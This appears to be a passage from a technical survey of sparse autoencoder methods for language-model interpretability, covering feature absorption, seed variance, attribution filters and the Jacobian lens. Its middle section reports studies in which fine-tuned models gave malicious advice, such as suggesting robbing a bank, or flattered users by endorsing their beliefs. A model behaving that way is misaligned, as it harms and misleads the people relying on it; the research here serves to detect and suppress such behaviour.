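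One test for hedging in language models was to add 64 latents to trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and continue the training. If the old latents had been hedging, they would have contained pieces of features that now had their own latents, and their directions should change along those of the new latents. They did, most strongly in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. The effect shrank as the dictionaries grew but remained at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. In a separate run with only one added latent, that latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

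Changing an SAE's width therefore trades one kind of error for another. A language model almost certainly has more features than any practical SAE has latents, so hedging may be normal.

Limiting the number of active latents too tightly produces similar mixtures, even when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features in every latent. Its squared reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. The paper proves that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training that starts there will move away from it. Too high an L0 also produced mixtures, but many latents remained correct.

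This undermines a common way of comparing SAEs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. In the toy model, that would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. It also counts against the idea that sparser is better, since the right L0 is the number of features actually active, which nobody knows for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder, on the grounds that mixed latents overlap more than clean ones. In Gemma 2 2B, their estimate matched the L0 at which small groups of latents worked best as classifiers. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

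### A different seed, a different dictionary

Suppose three features are equally frequent and equally large, and the dictionary has room for two latents. The saving formula gives the same value for any two of the features, so the SAE's random initialisation determines which two it learns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this sort of thing happens. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. On an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, two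 SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

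The model may have a very large number of real features, with each SAE learning a different sample of them, which would explain why the unshared latents can be interpretable. The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew, which fits this explanation only if the pool of features is far larger than the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose prefer to treat an SAE as one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model uses.

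SAEs trained with the $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$ penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with that penalty had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Longer training also increased the overlap. But even partial disagreement matters to someone looking for a particular working variable. If an SAE has no latent for "spider", that is weak evidence that the model has no such variable, since an SAE trained with another seed might have that latent.

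### Comparisons with random baselines

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores, such as how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. These scores are informative only if an SAE that has found none of the true features does badly on them.

Bricken and colleagues' control with shuffled weights was encouraging because they could make little sense of many of the resulting latents. Using automated scoring, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reached the less encouraging conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. This is probably because a transformer with random weights still turns different words into different activations, so a latent can respond cleanly to one family of words even though the model has learned nothing about them.

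Korznikov and colleagues ran the complementary test, with a trained language model and partly random SAEs. They used 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The first froze the decoder directions at random values. The second let them move, but only while they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The third froze the encoder directions, so chance largely determined when each latent fired. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

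| SAE | Variance explained | Classifying with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The classification score measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment or language of a text, where guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values between two prompts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts alone. For automated descriptions, the version with restricted decoder directions scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

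Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so the scores cannot establish that an SAE has learned real features. This seems right for descriptions and classification. With tens of thousands of latents, some will align with any given concept by chance, so a good classifier is easy to find even in a random dictionary.

The causal result is less damaging than it looks, because the "near random" latents could have learned a good deal about the model. The version that matches the trained SAE is the one whose decoder directions could move. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature it was originally at right angles to. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02.

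The version with a frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it does much worse at editing. Its score of 0.554 is close to no success, because an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving every other fact alone. This is also why editing scores hardly differ on Llama 3 8B, where one baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE of the same design. Across all settings, the paper's significance tests favour the trained SAEs in 21 of 30 classification comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The paper describes its findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

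The causal score is the best evidence in the table that training finds directions the model uses, at least in the layer where editing works. Most demonstrations of SAEs rely on easily described latents, which are much weaker evidence.

### Latents that are active all the time

SAEs produce a fair number of latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens. If sparsity were a good sign that a direction is real, we would expect these latents to be artifacts of training, as researchers have often suspected.

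Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations. The saving formula would predict this, because a feature that is often present saves a lot.

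Most of the densest latents come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line.

Some of these directions have measurable effects on what the model writes. One pair of latents in layer 12 appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. For several such pairs, pushing the activation towards one latent made the model's continuation favour the topic that latent had followed in the same text. A language model judge could usually identify the favoured topic when it was given examples from that text. For the casino pair, 4% of its judgements were unclear, compared with 71% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register that holds the current topic.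 A label based on the latent's top texts would not capture this, because the topic changes from text to text.

Other dense latents lie along directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on any token's logit. Ablating some of them still changed how spread out the model's predictions were. Holding the normalisation scale fixed reduced this effect. A plausible mechanism is that a large component along one of these directions makes the whole vector longer, so normalisation shrinks the other components and the model becomes less certain.

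The evidence that the model uses dense latents is stronger for some types than for others. For latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph, the evidence is mainly a correlation between activation and position, and ablating some of the latents along ignored directions had almost no effect. But the cases with causal evidence show that discarding latents because they are dense would discard some that the model uses.

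### Matryoshka SAEs and other replies

Defenders of SAEs can accept most of these findings, because Peng and colleagues' case for discovery holds even if some latents miss cases, as the "starts with S" latent misses "short". Differences between seeds are a bigger problem for discovery, because a particular run may have no latent for a given variable. Training several SAEs would reduce that risk but take more compute.

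Others have changed the training. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025 and named after the Russian nesting dolls, are the main attempt to prevent absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_{1:m} \rVert_1 \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. A small inner dictionary has too few latents to include one for "short", so the reconstruction error is larger if its "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short".

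However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so Chanin and colleagues weight the dictionaries to balance the two. In a toy model, giving the inner dictionary a quarter of the weight of the full one made the two effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on classification, splitting and one test of targeted edits, but heavier weights on the inner dictionaries did better on a related editing test. They do not expect a single set of weights to remove both problems for every feature.

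Unlike an ordinary SAE, a Matryoshka SAE orders its latents. Each level still minimises reconstruction error, so the early latents are the frequent and large ones, which are not necessarily the important ones. In the worked example, bookkeeping would go into the innermost dictionary and "spider" into the outermost one, if it got a latent at all.

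## Picking out the latents that matter: filters and effect-aware training

Although SAE training doesn't account for how much each latent affects the language model's output, the finished dictionary may well contain a latent for "spider". The researcher then has to pick it out from the hundred or so latents active on the same token. To find the latents that matter, researchers have used the language model's later layers both to score the latents of a finished SAE and to change which latents an SAE learns during training.

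### Filtering a finished dictionary

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) developed a filtering procedure on the small model Pythia 70M. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, then looked for the latents behind subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

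The procedure starts with an output measure. In the verb agreement experiment, this was the difference in log probability between the singular and plural verb forms, and each prompt was paired with one whose subject differed in number. A latent for "a verb comes next" has about the same value on both prompts in a pair. Patching its value from one prompt into the other therefore changes little, and the latent gets a low score. If the measure were just the probability of "have", latents that predict any verb could rank highest, which would suggest that the measure is too broad.

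The next step is to score every active latent. To first order, replacing a latent's value $z_i$ with its value $z_i'$ on the paired prompt changes the output $y$ by

$$(z_i' - z_i)\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x y)$$

With $z_i' = 0$, this estimates the effect of ablating the latent and equals the latent's attribution with the sign reversed. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the latents.

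This estimate fails where the response has levelled off. Marks and colleagues found it accurate for most latents but too small in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. In the earlier example, a layer responds to the amount $s$ of "spider" as $\min(s, 1)$, with $s = 3$. The gradient there is zero, but it is 1 at four of the ten points (0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9). The averaged estimate is $0.4 \times 3 = 1.2$, close to the true effect of 1. Researchers who ablate only the top-ranked latents will miss this error, because they never ablate the latents with falsely low scores. They need to ablate a sample of low-scoring latents too.

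The researcher then keeps the latents whose scores exceed some threshold. To choose it, one can measure how much of the model's behaviour the selected set $C$ reproduces by itself:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}$$

Here $y(C)$ is the average output when everything outside $C$ is fixed at its average value, $y(M)$ is the output of the intact model, and $y(\varnothing)$ is the output with everything fixed. On average over four sentence types, fewer than 100 units reproduced most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half. Faithfulness was lower, at 0.21, for the one diagram that the researchers examined in detail, for which they raised the threshold until only 86 units remained, few enough to label by hand.

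Running the model with the selected latents ablated tests whether it relies on them. Ablating only a few of the top latents eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb form, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. Ablating latents together as well as one at a time helps because two of them may carry the same information. A latent can pass this test and still be mislabeled, as the "short" latent was in the spelling task.

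These SAEs failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues treated this error as an extra unit at each position, with its own score. A high score means that the output depends on something for which the dictionary has no latent. Deleting the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while deleting those in the attention and MLP layers did less harm. The comparison with neurons unfairly favors the SAEs because an error unit is a whole vector, so a set of 100 units that includes several of them holds much more information than 100 single numbers.

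Last, the selected latents should also work on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Otherwise the set may include latents that matter only for particular words in the sample. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness on new prompts, but only from layer 2 upwards, because latents in the earliest layers mostly respond to specific tokens and they had no reason to expect those latents to carry over.

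Filtering leaves a list short enough for a person to check. In one case, a classifier was meant to tell professors from nurses, but gender perfectly predicted profession in its training data. A person read through the latents the classifier relied on and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to the task, without needing any examples of male nurses or female professors. On balanced data, accuracy on profession then rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and accuracy on gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The labels of the filtered latents were evidently accurate enough to guide the choice of which to ablate.

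### Ranking by change in activation

If a behaviour appears after extra training, one can also shorten the list without gradients by looking for latents that became more active along with the behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied an effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. After fine-tuning on insecure code, or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance, the company's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

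The researchers had an SAE with 2.1 million latents for a middle layer of the model. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. To make the ranking stable, they averaged it over nine misaligned models. They kept the top 1,000.

They then tested each of these by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activation at every token. Steering too strongly in almost any direction makes the model's text incoherent, so they limited the strength to what left at most 10% of answers incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same limit to steer other models. Ten latents both made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models better behaved when subtracted. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent.

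That latent ranked only tenth by activation. The activation difference produced a good shortlist, but the steering test identified which latents mattered. Steering 1,000 latents and grading the results takes a lot of compute, and the researchers had no causal evidence about the other two million.

Some of those turned out to matter. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examines the other end of the same ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The one that fell furthest represents clear explanatory writing and is most active at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the best latents at this end did little to misalign the original model when subtracted. They seem to protect against misalignment without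 causing it, and a filter that selects only for increases would miss them.

The method also requires two closely related models, or at least two datasets, that differ in the behaviour, so it would not help find "spider" in a single run of a single model.

### Ranking by attribution in a large model

Because of these limits, two of the same researchers returned to attribution in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). Their method needed only one model, as long as it sometimes produced the unwanted behaviour. They sampled pairs of completions from the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without.

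Let $L$ be the model's loss on a completion, which is lower when the model finds the completion more probable, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ of the prompt. The attribution of latent $i$ at that token is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over a wide range of text. A latent scores highly if moving its direction back to the average would make the completion less probable. They averaged this over the tokens of the prompt, subtracted the score for the good completion from the score for the bad one, and averaged the difference over many pairs. The subtraction reduces the influence of whatever the two completions share, such as their topic.

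The formula's baseline is the average activation instead of zero, so a direction at its usual level gets a score near zero even if the model depends on it. For example, a direction for "this text is in English" would rank low on ordinary English prompts. The formula also measures the activation along the decoder direction without using the encoder, so a "starts with S" latent that absorption has switched off on "short" could still get some score, since the activation still has a component in that direction. But latents with similar directions will also get similar scores, whichever of them is active.

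One case study used 35 pairs of completions and a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. Another used 148 pairs and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both, the researchers compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by activation difference from a well-behaved model. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

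Steering is a slightly awkward test of this filter. Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish the gradient, which finds directions that could cause a completion, from attribution, which finds directions that did cause it because they were also active. Pushing a latent up in a separate, well-behaved model tests whether it could cause the behavior, while pushing it down in the misbehaving model comes closer to testing whether it did. The attribution list did better on both tests.

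The same latent ranked first in both case studies and was also the strongest for steering in each, with a 53% increase in misalignment in one and a 40% increase in unwanted endorsement in the other. It is most active on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model's writing aggressive and extreme. A label based on the texts that activate it most, such as "political commentary", would have given little reason to connect it with either behaviour.

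### Input scores and output scores

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures how often a latent's label, based on its top texts, is a poor guide to its effects. It gives each latent two scores, both of which use the logit lens.

They first apply the logit lens to the latent's decoder direction and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores, here called $\ell$. The input score compares these with the text on which the latent is active. From each of 20 to 100 texts that activate the latent strongly, they take the single token with the highest activation. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that are also in $\ell$:

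$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

The output score measures what happens when they turn the latent up. On the neutral prompt "In my experience,", they raise the latent by ten times the value of the most active latent and look at the model's next-token prediction. They find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest there, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

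$|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. In practice the score is close to the probability, because with 250,000 tokens a rank of 2,500 reduces it by only 1%. On a neutral prompt the original term is negligible, so one forward pass per latent is enough.

The experiment covered 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round. Few latents scored highly on both.

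One latent in layer 8 of the smaller model activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it has no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeats "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its top tokens are all forms of "hair". Steering with it produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

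A few latents have high scores of both kinds, and they tend to behave like the "primary" latent. One whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses", which is lower on its list of 20 tokens. This latent passes the output filter even though it seems to represent a word the model has just read.

To test the output score as a filter, Arad and colleagues steered with each latent on 50 prompts, generated up to 20 tokens each time, and counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared per text. They chose the steering strength that best balanced this count against fluency. Without a filter, the average was 0.5–0.6. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to 1.1–1.4. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by about 0.4. Random subsets of the same sizes did not improve it significantly.

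The filter also does more than select late-layer latents. Their average was about 0.8 before filtering and 1.1–1.4 after.

Because the filter and this test count the same 20 tokens, some of the gain is almost guaranteed. The researchers therefore also used AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table shows the average scores for 1,000 pairs of concepts and latents in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

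| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered latents with AxBench's published scores. Their own unfiltered run already scored much higher than those, possibly because they had to sample new instructions. Compared with that run, the strictest filter multiplies the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter, so they measure how well steering works when a good latent exists. Filtering doesn't improve steering towards the missing concepts.

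A more basic problem with using the output score to find working variables is that it is high only for latents that make the model say their own top tokens. In the web-spinning prompt, "spider" matters because it makes "8" more likely, and the score doesn't count that effect. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, which Arad and colleagues take as a sign that they play intermediate roles. We would expect to find many working variables in those layers, so a filter of this kind would probably discard many of them.

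### End-to-end training

No filter can recover a variable for which the SAE has no latent. That requires changing the training.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error altogether. In an end-to-end SAE, the reconstruction goes back into the language model, the remaining layers run as usual, and the loss compares the resulting prediction $\hat{y}$ with the original prediction $y$:

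$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The language model's weights stay fixed. The SAE can now drop a large component of an activation without increasing the loss, provided the component has no effect on the model's prediction.

The risk is that the SAE finds a different way to produce the same output. Its reconstruction might contain a direction that the model normally uses for something else, or never uses, but that happens to push the final prediction the right way. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also penalises differences in the activations of later layers:

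$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 + \beta \sum_{k > \ell} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the SAE's own layer, $x^{(k)}$ is the original activation in a later layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation in that layer after the substitution. They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and picked three from layer 6 that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts.

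| | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end | End-to-end with later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents active per token | 69.4 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| Latents in use overall | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.125 |

So about half of an ordinary SAE's active latents represent things that hardly affect the next token. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much training data did not close the gap.

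The concern about alternative routes was justified. With the pure end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Two runs with different seeds also learned quite different latents, so many dictionaries can evidently produce the same output. This is a serious fault in a method for finding the model's own variables. With the extra term, errors in later layers were close to those of an ordinary SAE, and the latents were similar from one seed to the next. However, the extra term brings back some of the old objective, because it rewards reproducing anything in the later layers, whether or not the model uses it.

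Training with the extra term took 2–3.5 times as long. The resulting SAEs got the same automated interpretability scores as ordinary SAEs at the same L0, and higher scores in two of three layers at the same prediction loss.

### Gradients in the selection rule

Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the loss alone and use effects to decide which latents may be active. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) started by observing that the size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. When they added random vectors to GPT-2's activations, the effect of a change could vary by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on its direction.

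Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE with a different ranking. It keeps the $K$ latents with the largest

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \lvert d_i \cdot \nabla_x L \rvert$$

where $L$ is the language model's prediction loss. The second term is the size of the latent's attribution, multiplied by a constant. They set $\beta$ to 100,000. That sounds extreme, but the average gradient along a latent's direction was only two to three hundred-thousandths, so the attribution term was typically two or three times as large as the activation itself. The loss is still reconstruction error. Because only the selected latents receive updates, the dictionary drifts towards directions that affect the output.

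On GPT-2 Small, the gradient SAE reconstructed activations about as accurately as a TopK SAE, and putting its reconstructions into the model harmed predictions slightly less. The clearest difference was in steering. Olmo and colleagues measured how much probability steering with each latent added to the tokens its direction favours under the unembedding. The gain was over five times as large for the gradient SAE's latents as for TopK latents, and steering affected other tokens less. The best latents were about equally strong in both SAEs, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents that did nothing.

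Three human raters judged the gradient SAE's latents about as interpretable as TopK latents. They rated end-to-end latents slightly lower, which differs a little from Braun and colleagues' automated scores. A possible drawback of the gradient SAE is more feature splitting, since its neighbouring directions were more alike.

Like Arad and colleagues' score, this steering test favours latents that promote their own tokens. A second reservation is about the selection rule. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder because an MLP layer could compute much the same thing from the activation. The gradient SAE lacks that advantage because its selection depends on the prediction loss, and therefore on the actual next token, which the model has not seen. A latent can switch on because of information that is not in the activation, so its activity no longer describes the model's state at that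 point. The gradient SAE researchers also note that a local gradient may mislead where the model is insensitive to small changes and sensitive to large ones. Attribution has the same weakness when used as a filter.

### Sparse connections

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concerns what one MLP layer does with its input. The method trains two TopK SAEs together, one on the layer's input and one on its output. Composing the first SAE's decoder, the MLP and the second SAE's encoder gives a function $f$ from input latents $s$ to output latents. Its Jacobian is the table of rates

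$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial s_j}$$

which records how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly. Alongside the two reconstruction errors, training pushes as many of these entries as possible towards zero. With 50,000 latents on each side the full table would have 2.5 billion entries, but only the $K$ active latents on each side can have nonzero ones, so at $K = 32$ there are at most 1,024 per token.

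The idea is that a good set of variables should make the computation simple as well as the activations. If one output latent depends on three input latents instead of thirty, a person can see how the layer computed it. Training this way reflects what later layers use more closely than ordinary SAE training does. But the extra term does not measure importance. On its own it would favour latents that don't matter, since an input latent that affects nothing has a column of zeros. Only the requirement to reconstruct the layer's output counteracts this. The method is therefore better suited to tracing connections between latents than to deciding which latents matter.

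### Training on one task

Another option is to keep the objective and change the data. The names in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" account for a tiny share of the variation in general text, but for most of it in a dataset made up only of such sentences. In the saving formula, restricting the data this way raises $p$ for everything relevant to the task.

Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs trained only on the task with SAEs trained on general web text, using GPT-2 Small. They built a reference dictionary by hand from three attributes: the two names and their order. When they changed an attribute by removing one of the dictionary's directions and adding another, the model gave the intended answer more than 80% of the time. Editing 2–6 latents in the task-trained SAEs achieved part of this effect, most clearly for the order of the names. The web-text SAEs often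 needed edits to 32 or more latents, and some of those edits replaced nearly the whole activation.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs whose encoders were fitted to the task data but whose decoder directions were frozen at random values. These did much worse than normal task SAEs, so learning the directions helped. But they controlled this one behaviour about as well as SAEs trained on web text. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might improve both results.

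A task SAE is useful only for its task, so the researcher needs a new one for each task. Task SAEs are also still biased towards large components. The SAEs that learned only the larger of two attributes when the model needed both were task SAEs.

More recently, in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) trained SAEs with 256 latents on GPT-2 Medium, using only reasoning questions, and then fitted a linear graph that predicts each latent from the others. They ablated latents in this graph and never ran the language model with a latent removed. Ablating latents with many outgoing connections had 5.7 times the effect of ablating random ones, compared with 2.5 times for the most active latents. Latents with many connections will naturally have larger effects in the graph, so this result is weak evidence about which latents matter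 to the language model.

### Importance for one output or for many

Most of these filters rank latents by their importance for a chosen output, such as a verb form or malicious advice. Someone who wants a general list of the variables a model uses has no particular output to choose.

This removes some, but far from all, of the advantage that Peng and colleagues claimed for SAEs, which was finding concepts nobody had thought of. A researcher can know the output without knowing the variable the model used to produce it. In the Dallas and Austin example, the researcher supplies the answer, "Austin", and the filter returns "Texas".

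Defenders of filtering can also reply that attribution can cover more than one output. Latents are shared across tokens and prompts, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out, so averaging a latent's scores over enough different outputs should give something like its general importance. The latent for heated argument, which ranked first for two behaviours that seemed unrelated, is a small example of what such an average could find. End-to-end training already works this way, because its loss covers every next-token prediction in a large body of text.

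The result depends heavily on how we average the effects. Signed scores can cancel, so we might average their absolute values. In the earlier example, the bookkeeping latent changes the output by 0.03 on 5% of tokens, for an average of 0.0015. The "spider" latent changes it by 4 on one token in 10,000, for an average of 0.0004, which makes bookkeeping nearly four times as important. Squaring the effects before averaging reverses the order, and averaging only over tokens where each latent is active makes "spider" more than 100 times as important. None of these averages is correct in general, because each reflects a different idea of what it means for a variable to matter.

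Apart from the problem with frequency, adding up a latent's effects may be the wrong way to rank it. Nanda is interested in concepts that many different tasks can use. A latent with a moderate effect on fifty kinds of question fits that description better than one with a huge effect on a single kind, so counting the outputs a latent affects might be more useful. That still requires a collection of tasks, and the choice of tasks would influence the ranking. J-lens kurtosis is an attempt to rank latents without such a collection. It measures how sharply the Jacobian lens's scores for a latent's direction peak on a few tokens.

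## The case for reading activations through the vocabulary

J-lens kurtosis ranks SAE latents by how closely they match words, so it works as a filter only if words are a good guide to what the model uses. The argument that they are relies on the Jacobian lens, which gives each token a direction in each layer. These directions come from the model's gradients, and the procedure does not favor ones that are rarely active.

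### From an activation to a ranked list

Consider a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The remaining layers carry the change upwards and attention carries it to later positions, so it alters the final-layer vector at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. If the change is small enough, its effect is close to linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it:

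$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The matrix has a row for each entry of the final vector and a column for each entry of the intermediate vector. Each cell is the rate at which its row's entry changes as its column's entry changes.

Every prompt and every pair of positions gives a different Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average them into a single matrix for each layer:

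$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling pretraining data. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

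$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of tokens. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector of one token, written $v_w$ for token $w$. The score of $w$ before the softmax is $v_w \cdot h_\ell$, apart from the scaling that normalisation applies. The token "spider" therefore has its own direction in every layer, and researchers can use that direction to edit activations as well as read them.

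In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model just counted to five. As it did, the lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the list switched to the next token. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts were mostly noise.

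### Why the lens averages over prompts

On the web-spinning prompt, a push along the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely, but that effect depends on the prompt. In other contexts, the same push would mainly make the model more likely to mention a spider at some point.

Suppose moving the activation one unit along the direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.2 in a typical context, and raises the logit of "8" by 4 on the web-spinning prompt. A Jacobian from that prompt alone would associate the direction mainly with "8". If only one prompt in 1,000 asks about legs, the average effect on "8" is 0.004, while the average effect on "spider" is still about 0.2. Averaging therefore preserves the direction's tendency to make the model say a word across contexts, while making effects specific to one prompt negligible.

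Few of the prompts mention spiders, so the average can miss how later layers respond to "spider". If they respond only above a certain amount, a small increase from zero has no effect, and nearly every prompt contributes a gradient of zero.

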